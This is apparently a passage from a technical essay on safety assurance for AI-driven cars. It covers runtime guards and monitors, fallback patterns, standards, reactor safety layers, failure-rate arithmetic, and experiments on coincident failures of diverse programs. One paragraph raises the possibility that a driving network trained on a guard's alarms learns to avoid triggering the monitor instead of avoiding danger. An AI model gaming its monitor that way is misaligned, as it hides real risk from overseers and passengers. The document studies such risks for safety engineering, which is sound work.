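Even a new planner can affect perception. If it follows lorries more closely than the old one did, the lorries hide more of the road from the cameras, and error rates measured with the old planner may no longer apply. Wan and colleagues therefore require the limit on perception errors to hold whatever the planner does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discussed the same effect in 2017, called it minor for any reasonable way of driving, and proposed to correct for it by adjusting the test data. They may be right, but their claim is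 about real traffic and would have to be tested for each new planner.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no guard can escape. Suppose that driving on is safe if the road is empty and unsafe if there is a pedestrian. Let α be the chance that the guard permits driving on when the pedestrian is there, and β the chance that it refuses when the road is empty. Let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 if the data look the same to 1 if they never overlap. Then

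α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensor data look the same with and without the pedestrian, a guard that lets the car proceed on 99% of empty roads will also let it proceed at least 99% of the time when the pedestrian is there. If δ is 0.9, it will still do so at least 9% of the time. For the guard to let the car proceed only one time in 1,000 when the pedestrian is there, while stopping it on no more than 1% of empty roads, the sensors would need a δ of at least 0.989.

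A designer can still avoid the dilemma by running the car on an isolated track, where there are no pedestrians. Elsewhere, the car can choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as slowing down until it could stop in time, or hand over to the fallback. The guard can't resolve the ambiguity through a cleverer calculation.

Other recent papers state related assumptions explicitly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines an ideal monitor and notes that even this monitor can misjudge the risk, because it has only observations, not the system's full state. The paper calls a monitor "cautious" if it never rates the risk lower than the ideal monitor does, so a cautious monitor can still underestimate the real danger. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) bases its safety condition on an idealised pair, a perfect observer and a controller,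 that always keeps the system in a safe set.

The independence theorem is most useful for the backup guard. Because this guard is last in the chain, everything upstream counts as the generator, including the AI perception and the action guard. The backup guard's proof still holds whatever changes are made to them, provided that it has its own sensing, a certified fallback and final control over every command. But the theorem assumes a single gate. If one guard controlled the brakes and another the steering, Wan and colleagues say that the risk accounting would have to be redone.

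### What independence do engineering patterns and standards demand?

The doer/checker/fallback pattern is an established way to divide safety work between components of different quality. The doer plans and drives, the checker decides whether the plan is safe, and the fallback brings the vehicle to a safe state if the checker rejects the plan. A doer and checker alone can only shut the system down, which is fine for a machine that is safe when it stops but not for a car in a fast lane. Bloomfield and Rushby arrive at this pattern by splitting their backup guard into a perception part and an action part.

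The pattern needs all three channels to be independent of one another. If one fault affects both the doer and the checker, the checker may approve a bad plan. If it affects the doer and the fallback, the checker rejects the bad plan but hands control to a fallback with the same fault. A fault in the checker and the fallback is dangerous even when the doer works, because the checker may reject a good plan and hand control to the faulty fallback. Running the channels on separate computers doesn't make them independent if all three use the same camera images. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues give a shared input stream as an example of what can make a learned sensor and its guard fail together.

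In aviation, the corresponding document is ASTM F3269, a 2017 standard practice for safely bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as an industry endorsement of guarding AI with conventional components. It follows the Simplex pattern, surrounding the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The complex function can remain unassured, but the other three components and the data that the monitor uses need assurance that matches the hazard.

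F3269 mainly requires that the complex function cannot corrupt or bypass the parts that restrain it. It does not require a second, differently built version of that function. This suits a geofenced drone better than a car, because a car has no assured source of data about pedestrians.

The car industry's standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most). Ordinary quality management, or QM, is below A. Under a procedure called decomposition, engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements. They can develop both to level B, one to C and the other to A, or one to D and the other to QM. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent, so two copies of the same software generally don't qualify. Engineers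 must look for causes that would make the two fail together and for failures that could spread from one to the other.

The split between D and QM, with a learned planner at QM and a conventional guard at D, works for a guarded AI system if the guard is a backup with its own sensing. An action guard on a shared model can't use this split, because it can't satisfy the requirement by itself. If the requirement is not to hit pedestrians, the guard depends on the perception system to report them, so the perception system would have to meet level D as well.

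Splitting the requirement between two learned perception systems at level B raises another difficulty. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as hardware faults and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car without malfunctions can still crash because its decision logic is poor. Perception can fail in the same way, since a network that runs exactly as its developers built it can still miss a pedestrian. Two such networks could run on separate computers with separate power supplies and cameras, and still both miss a person in an unusual costume because no such costume appeared in either network's training data.

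## When does AI perception reduce the demands on a backup guard?

A learned perception system that cannot meet a safety requirement by itself may still be useful in front of a backup guard that can meet it. Bloomfield and Rushby require only that this middle layer reduce how often the guard has to act. Nuclear engineers have long divided safety work between layers in this way.

### Control, limitation and shutdown

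The EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor, shows how the nuclear layers work together. In normal running, its control system moves neutron-absorbing rods in small steps to hold the coolant at the right temperature. If a disturbance pushes the plant towards or past its normal limits, limitation functions alert the operators and correct the disturbance. One of these functions, the partial trip, drops only some of the reactor's 89 rod assemblies into the core, so the power falls quickly but the reactor keeps running. If a reading still crosses a set point that protects a safety limit, for example because the water level in a steam generator is too low, the protection system shuts the reactor down, as the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes.

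The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* covers the limitation functions under the heading "Control Systems Not Required for Safety". One stated aim of these systems is to keep the plant available by reducing the need for protective actions. Limitation has a slightly higher safety status in the British version of the design. EDF and AREVA's pre-construction safety report, the *PCSR* (2012), puts the limitation system in safety Class 2, one level below the protection system, which EDF Energy lists as Class 1.

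Avoiding a shutdown saves money and also avoids some risk. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops, and that heat must be removed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a complete shutdown can need expert operators as well as automatic equipment. They cite Fukushima, where the reactors shut down after the earthquake but then lost their cooling.

The layers in front of a backup guard can make it more effective, as well as reduce how often it has to act. The EPR's control systems keep the plant within the starting conditions that its safety analysis assumes, so if something goes wrong, the protection system is responding to a situation that engineers have analysed. Similarly, a car can keep its speed low enough for its braking guard to stop it in time.

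### A cardboard box on the road

A car whose backup guard brakes hard for an empty cardboard box has the same problem as a reactor that shuts down too readily. Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a safety layer, with its own AI perception, between the primary system and the guard. This layer detects the obstruction early enough to change lanes "just in case", even though it doesn't recognise the box either.

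Strictly speaking, the box places no demand on the backup guard because it poses no danger, so the hard stop would be a spurious intervention. A middle layer can reduce both spurious braking and braking for real danger. In the case of the box, it removes the danger of a rear-end collision.

At 100 km/h, the car has to start changing lanes about 160 m from the box to be out of the lane before the backup guard brakes. This assumes that the guard brakes at the last moment at which it can still stop the car, which is 57 m before the box with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². A gentle lane change of 3.5 m, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², takes 3.7 seconds, and the car covers 104 m in that time. If the safety layer detects the box only at 100 m, the car would need a sideways acceleration of nearly 6 m/s², which is hardly gentler than the emergency stop. It could slow down instead,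 since the guard's braking point moves closer to the box as the speed falls.

### Fewer demands, but not always fewer accidents

The rate at which danger gets past the backup guard is

rate of harm = demand rate × pfd

If a backup guard faces one demand every 1,000 hours and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻⁴, it fails when needed at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If an AI layer removes 95% of the demands, that rate seems to fall to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

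That calculation assumes that the pfd stays the same, but the pfd is an average over easy and hard demands. In ten million hours, the car places 10,000 demands on the guard, and the guard fails on one of them. Suppose the AI layer handles 9,500 demands, all of which the guard would have handled anyway. The guard now faces 500 demands and still fails on the same one, so its pfd has risen to 2 × 10⁻³. The rate of harm is still 10⁻⁷ per hour, even though interventions have fallen twentyfold.

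| What the AI layer removes | Demands per hour | pfd | Harm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 95% of demands, easy and hard alike | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 95% of demands, including half of those the guard would fail | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 95% of demands, including none that the guard would fail | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |

If the AI layer removes a share s of the demands on which the guard would fail, and adds no dangers of its own, the new rate of harm is the old rate multiplied by 1 − s. Removing demands that the guard would have handled does not change this rate. The share s is harder to measure than the overall drop in demands. A fleet's operator will soon notice that emergency stops have become rarer, but in this example it would take ten million hours of driving without the AI layer to produce one case in which the guard fails. To measure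 s, engineers would have to create such cases deliberately, in simulation or on a track.

AI perception and a backup guard could plausibly struggle with the same cases, because a stopped lorry in clear daylight is easy for almost any detector and a person in dark clothes in fog is hard for most of them. But their weaknesses need not overlap. For example, a lidar guard may miss a glass barrier that a camera network recognises from its frame.

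Fewer interventions can still improve safety if the interventions are risky. Suppose one emergency stop in 1,000 causes a collision from behind. At one stop per 1,000 hours, that is one collision in a million hours, ten times the rate at which danger gets past the guard. Cutting stops twentyfold reduces the collision rate to one in 20 million hours. Most of these collisions would be milder than the crash the guard is there to prevent, so the two rates shouldn't simply be added, but a designer who ignored the collisions would undervalue the AI layer.

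*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes separate measures for these effects. "Safety gain" compares the system with and without its monitor, "residual hazard" compares the monitored system with an ideal one, and "availability cost" measures how much the monitor's interventions reduce the system's usefulness. In the last row of the table, the AI layer makes the car more available, but its safety gain is zero unless the stops it avoids were dangerous.

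### When a better driver makes its guard less effective

The mix of demands on the guard also changes when developers retrain the primary system. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car. A separate monitor used lidar, without machine learning, to track objects ahead and braked if the car came too close to stop.

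The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trip with the monitor on, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, which equals one minus its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

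The second and fifth versions of the network make the clearest comparison:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

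In all four conditions, the fifth version had a lower crash rate than the second without the monitor but a higher one with it. The largest reversal came with twice as many vehicles, where the fifth version's crash rate was 26% lower without the monitor and 18% higher with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage on the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

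This is worse than the pessimistic case in the calculation above, where safety didn't improve. A layer that only removes demands can't raise the rate of harm. But retraining produces a driver that makes different mistakes, and some of the new ones were evidently harder for the monitor to handle. Still, the fifth version crashed less than the first in every condition, with or without the monitor.

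Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even their best network crashed about once every 3.4 km in normal traffic, and a mature driving system may behave quite differently. The monitor also couldn't cause crashes in their set-up, because its false alarms never applied the brakes. Its false-alarm rate was between 0.4% and 1%. If each of the simulator's ten steps per second counts as one check, even 0.5% means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, too often for a real car that brakes at each alarm to make much progress.

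Engineers often take the shortcut of testing the driver and the monitor separately and multiplying the results. Terrosi and colleagues conclude from the experiment that engineers must instead test the pair together after every change to the learned part, which is much more work. The underlying theory is older. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) argues that a primary program with a checker is difficult to assess for the same reasons as several versions of a program running side by side, and for some subtler ones. Engineers had considered only the side-by-side arrangement controversial.

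None of this contradicts the theorem that a backup guard's proof still holds after any change to the AI in front of it. A proof that the guard will stop the car for every stationary obstacle above a certain height, within its stated conditions, covers each such obstacle, so it doesn't matter which ones the AI leaves to the guard. A measured pfd, by contrast, describes the guard's performance on only one mixture of demands. Engineers therefore have to repeat the measurement more often when less of the guard's assurance comes from proof.

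### What a middle layer has to add

To improve safety, the middle layer must deal with some of the situations that the backup guard can't, for example by detecting them earlier. A simple braking guard at a junction can't predict whether a crossing car will give way, but a layer with learned perception could detect that the car isn't slowing and slow down before the situation becomes urgent. Bloomfield and Rushby give a larger-scale example in which the safety layer rejects the fastest route because the road may be icy, which would remove demands that braking guards handle badly.

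The middle layer's response should also be gentler than the backup guard's, or the car will merely exchange one abrupt manoeuvre for another. The layer can also use a gentle response when it is unsure whether there is an obstacle. Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h adds a few seconds to the journey and cuts the car's emergency stopping distance from 38 m to 22 m. If there is an obstacle after all, and the guard detects it only at 30 m, the guard still has to brake, but it can now stop the car in time.

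How much an action guard can reduce demands on the backup guard depends on where it gets its information. An action guard that uses the primary system's local model can catch bad plans but not missed objects. If 60% of the demands come from missed objects and 40% from bad plans, it can remove at most 40% of them. Separate sensors, or at least separate perception software, raise that limit, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this diversity gives some assurance that demands will fall.

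Every new layer also makes mistakes. If a safety layer changes lanes unnecessarily once every ten hours, and one in a million of these lane changes causes a crash, it adds 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, which equals the total rate of harm in the first row of the calculation. A safety layer that reacts to every doubtful detection could therefore cancel its own benefit, even if none of its mistakes are as severe as phantom braking.

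### Planning around the backup guard

Even when every layer works as designed, the primary system must sometimes change a safe plan to keep the backup guard from braking.

A car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a parked van that sticks out into its lane. To pass, the car must move 2 m sideways, which takes two seconds at a comfortable 2 m/s², so it could start 28 m from the van and still clear it. But the guard brakes if the van is still in the car's path at 16 m, and by then the car has moved only about 0.7 m sideways. To avoid an emergency stop, the planner has to start the manoeuvre about 44 m away. If the next lane is still blocked at that point, the car has to slow down and wait, even if the lane would clear in time for it to pass safely.

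The planner therefore needs an accurate description of when the guard will act, so a change to the guard may require a change to the planner. If the guard's supplier adjusts the braking threshold and nobody updates the planner, a car that used to drive smoothly may start making emergency stops. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to develop all the layers as a whole while preserving the differences between them that the safety argument depends on, and they call these requirements challenging.

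A planner that avoids triggering the guard removes only demands that the guard would have detected, leaving the ones it misses. If developers also train the network on the guard's alarms, the network might learn to avoid the alarms instead of the dangers behind them. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether such training would further reduce the guard's coverage, but leave the question to future experiments. Until someone answers it, fewer interventions after such training are poor evidence that the car has become safer.

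### Letting the guard and the AI exchange information

*Synergistic Simplex* extends Perception Simplex, the lidar guard that can respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car. In the extended design, the guard and the AI perception system co-ordinate by sending information to each other.

When the planner proposes an action that breaks a safety constraint, the guard doesn't brake immediately. It sends the planner the constraint, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the guard's check, the car follows it, and otherwise the guard brakes. The proof that this is safe requires three things:

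- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state from which the guard has a safe action available, and taking that action always leads to another such state.
- The guard is operating within the conditions for which engineers verified it.

The proof treats checking and replanning as a single step. In practice, the planner would have to finish while the car still had room to stop.

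The team tested this link in nuPlan, a simulator for planning software, with an obstacle that the planner's own perception had missed. The car completed 29 of 39 routes. Success depended on whether the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the guard's braking zone, as with the cardboard box. In a similar test in CARLA, the driving network could not accept constraints. Without the guard, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With the guard, it never hit the obstacle but never finished the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. The two tests used different driving software, so the comparison only suggests how much replanning helps.

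Passing information from the AI to the guard is more contentious, because safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one. *Synergistic Simplex* allows it but restricts what the guard may use. The guard may not use anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then make both fail. It also may not use anything computed from the detector's output, because that would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover. It may use results from a separate branch, such as lane detection. The guard then brakes for an obstacle that the detector missed in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. With lane information, the car completed most of its runs past an obstacle in the next lane, taking about 15 seconds each, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network without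 a guard.

If lane detection is correct, the guard protects against missed obstacles as well as it did before. The interesting case is the one in which both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error by itself leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so when there is no guard, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the guard. When both errors are present, the chance of an unsafe action is:

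- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with *Synergistic Simplex*
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no guard

If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.2, these come to 10%, 19% and 55%. The guard that uses lane information is still much better than no guard, but in this situation its risk is nearly double that of the guard that ignores lane information.

*Synergistic Simplex* defends this trade-off on the grounds that a self-driving car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. A car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the guard does. This argument is reasonable for large errors but weaker for small ones. A lane boundary half a metre out of place may do no harm on an empty road, but the same error could cause this guard to place a stopped car in the wrong zone and release the accelerator when it should brake.

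The experiments didn't cover that case. They assumed correct lane detection, stationary obstacles and working sensors, and they took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. One network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera images and lidar data. The two outputs count as independent under the rule, even though one difficult scene could make the network get both wrong.

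## How much does diversity between AI systems buy?

A single network that finds both lanes and obstacles can get both wrong in one difficult scene, which is a reason to use two networks. Suppose each misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 demands. If the misses are unrelated, both networks miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million demands, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Bloomfield and Rushby present this calculation but call it simplistic.

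*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes having several AI models vote on each output, and still assumes that ensembles combine "models that make independent errors". It sensibly recommends using models with different architectures or training data, but these differences don't make their errors independent.

### Why failures coincide

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the networks fail independently. But if the first network misses someone, the scene is probably a hard one, perhaps dark or foggy, so the second network is more likely to miss the person too.

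Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs written by separate teams. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on it. For two programs picked at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

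P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average chance that one program fails and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match that prediction only if every input is equally difficult. Keeping the teams apart doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that they work separately.

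Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each of two perception channels fails in 1% of the hard scenes and never otherwise. Each channel has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ of scenes, a hundred times more often than independence predicts. The result depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is:

| Share of scenes that are hard | Chance that a channel fails in a hard scene | pfd of one channel | Chance that both fail |
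|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01% | 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

In the last row, the second channel adds nothing. An engineer who measured only each channel's overall pfd would get the same figure in all four rows.

Eckhardt and Lee's model also covers majority voting, which can do worse than a single program on the hardest inputs. If 10% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs fails on it 2.8% of the time. If 60% fail on it, the majority fails 65% of the time.

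Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs developed by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* makes the same point about "forced diversity", where the designer requires the versions to differ.

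In the example above, suppose 1% of scenes are still hard for each channel, but only a tenth of each channel's hard scenes are also hard for the other. The channels then fail together in 10⁻⁷ of scenes, ten times less often than before but ten times more often than if their failures were independent. If no scene is hard for both, they never fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

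The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and checked the results against those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

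Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs with two or more failures.

Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed too. If the two had failed independently, we would expect 0.3 joint failures in a million tests. The Irvine program was useless as a backup for these failures, even though the two programs' programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

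The shared mistakes fit the idea that some parts of a problem are harder than others. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. In a questionnaire, the students also largely agreed on which parts were hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said its programming process was casual, its problem small and its testing inadequate. They pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

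In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults differ. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. That is one side's account, but a NASA team that included one of the critics also rejected independence in a later experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

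Diversity still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority of three, about a seventeenth. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.0000015. In NASA's experiment the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, about twice what independence predicts. The benefit was large in both cases, but dependence raised the failure rate above the independence prediction by very different factors, which nobody could have predicted from the failure rates of single programs.

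*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded that diversity clearly brings some gain but that researchers disagree about how much. Measuring the gain directly is impractical when failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands, testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that channels fail independently at such low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing can support modest confidence in independence and reveal signs that channels do not fail independently.

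### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combining five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Failures overlapped across agents and programming languages, and many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

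Majority voting cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That is a useful reduction, but if the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed less than once. The gap is this large because many programs often failed on the same input. The experiment used AI to write conventional code, so it is not direct evidence about image recognition. But it suggests that buying two systems from different AI companies does not guarantee that their mistakes will be unrelated.

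Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. This figure partly reflects the quality of the individual programs, since two faultless programs will always outvote the third. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore separates reliability from "redundancy effectiveness", which is the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

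Even that fraction can make a system look safer than it is. When it is calculated from average failure rates, Knight and Leveson's groups of three programs achieved about 94% of the expected gain, but they still failed more than 25 times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently.

### What should two perception systems do differently?

Designers can vary the sensors, the training data, the network design or the task. Varying the networks has the most experimental support, because ensembles are often more reliable than their individual members. The arguments for varying the sensors or the task are stronger, but the evidence here doesn't measure how much doing so reduces joint misses on the road.

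On diversity of network design, Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that ensembles of perception systems outperform the individual systems, but it is difficult to show how much a particular ensemble gains. They also report that some deliberately constructed images disrupt any image classifier, so networks of different designs must share some weaknesses. Attackers search for such images, though, so their existence doesn't show how often two networks miss the same pedestrian in ordinary traffic.

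Studies of character recognition in the 1990s also showed that it matters whether networks make identical mistakes. If one network reads a 7 as a 1 and another reads it as a 2, their disagreement reveals a problem. Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian give the same output, so comparing them gives no warning.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe this research and their own trials of self-driving vehicles. They put the average gain from diverse pairs of conventional programs at one or two orders of magnitude, and warn engineers not to assume independence. In a small trial with a radio-controlled car, one network decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner and passed control to a specialist network for steering. The team reports a significant improvement over a single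 network, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Only one specialist steered at a time, so this trial is better evidence for dividing driving conditions between networks than for redundancy.

Training two networks on different data helps if one has seen examples that the other lacks. It helps much less when the dangerous cases come from a huge number of rare situations. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that driving is like this, and that hard cases don't become less frequent as engineers work through them. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi.

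Two networks trained on separate data can still fail in the same rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once in 100 million scenes, and a network fails on any kind it has never seen. Two companies each train a network on ten million scenes, collected separately. Each collection includes only about 10% of the kinds, and about 82% are missing from both. Each network therefore fails in about 0.9 of every 10,000 scenes, and both fail together in about 0.8, so the second network adds little protection in these situations. This is a pessimistic case, because real networks can sometimes handle unfamiliar situations.

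Separate collections of training images can also share wrong labels. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often use another AI system to label the images, because there are too many for people to label. If both companies use the same labelling system, both networks may learn its mistakes.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can fail in different conditions. A camera needs external light, while a lidar supplies its own, so darkness can be hard for the camera and easy for the lidar. The covariance between their failures can therefore be small or even negative. Fog, however, can degrade both.

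The TIGARS team's main vehicle, a converted golf cart, measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar. The lidar was also supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests it sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance badly, so both sensors were weak in the same place. The problem did not appear in simulation. The tests used an early prototype in a cramped room and don't establish how often a road vehicle would fail this way, but they show that a second sensor has to be tested in the situations where the first is expected to fail.

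The golf cart also shows the value of giving AI systems different tasks. Its network often classified a panel with a picture of a car on it as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. A second system that only had to detect obstructions could have stopped for the panel regardless of the label.

The lidar guard in Perception Simplex works this way. It has no trained parts, so gaps in training data can't cause it to miss an object. The team tested it by deleting an ordinary vehicle from the primary system's output, but objects that a network really misses may also be harder for the lidar to detect.

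### Retraining can remove the protection

The TIGARS team found another complication when it retrained a network that sorts computer traffic into harmless sessions and attacks. Accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before. These made up nearly half of its errors.

Bloomfield and colleagues call these "regression faults" and found them in ensembles too. In a car, the camera network might recognise a type of obstacle that the lidar tends to miss. If retraining makes the camera network miss it too, the car loses protection against that obstacle even though the network's average score improves. The team did not test whether this happens in perception, but the possibility is another reason to retest the layers together after retraining.

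### Disagreements and false alarms

Once a car has two perception systems, it needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose false alarms follow the same pattern as misses in the earlier example, with each system giving a false alarm in 1% of a particular 1% of scenes. The common rules then perform as follows:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
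| Two systems, react if either detects something | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 10,000 |
| Two systems, react only if both do | About 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three systems, majority vote | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

With two systems, the designer can reduce either misses or false alarms by a factor of 100, but the other roughly doubles. A third system reduces both, as long as it doesn't do even worse on the scenes that are hard for the first two. It also adds cost, computing load and another component to maintain.

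The golf cart had only two distance channels, so it couldn't take a majority vote. The designers trusted the lidar more and used the stereo camera as a check. In the laboratory, the camera's distance measurements sometimes disagreed with those derived from the object detector, especially at close range. The system sometimes classified an object as too close and braked, even when the object stayed at a safe distance. After a single such error, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again.

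The team proposed that the cart brake only after several brake signals in a row. This would filter out brief errors but delay the response to real obstacles. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m during an extra 0.3-second wait.

Fusion, which combines the systems' outputs into one model, can introduce new errors. If one system places a pedestrian 20 m ahead and the other places one at 22 m, the fusion software has to determine whether they detected the same person. If it wrongly merges the detections, one person disappears from the model, and if it wrongly keeps them separate, the car may brake for someone who isn't there. Even if it correctly merges them, averaging the distances gives 21 m, which is too far if the first system was right.

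Fusion also has to stay consistent over time. In the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, switching between sensors kept changing how the software classified her, so it never established her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say better fusion methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure them.

### Perception by prediction

In Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred form of fusion, the model predicts the sensors' readings, and large prediction errors trigger slower reasoning. This reverses the usual direction of perception, in which a system starts with an image and works out which objects produced it. They argue that the conventional approach is inherently difficult, because it reasons from effects back to causes, and that it gives too much weight to the latest reading. The local model already contains information from many earlier readings.

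A familiar special case, long used in tracking, shows how correcting a prediction combines sensors. Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead will be 40 m away, with a typical error of 1 m. The lidar measures 41 m with a typical error of 0.5 m, and the camera 38 m with a typical error of 2 m. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error:

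(1 × 40 + 4 × 41 + 0.25 × 38) / 5.25 ≈ 40.7 m

A whole street is too complicated for such a simple formula, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose Variational Bayes. This method replaces a probability calculation that is too hard to do exactly with a search for the best approximation among simpler probability distributions. They take the idea from predictive processing, a theory of human perception.

The slower process, which handles large prediction errors or "surprises", corresponds to the deliberate "System 2" of psychology. The routine updating corresponds to the fast "System 1". Suppose the car is tracking a vehicle some distance ahead, and the vehicle suddenly vanishes. The slower process infers that an undetected white lorry, hard to distinguish from the clouds behind it, is blocking the view, and adds the lorry to the model. The fast process then checks for signs of a lorry there, and the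 car can change lanes as a precaution.

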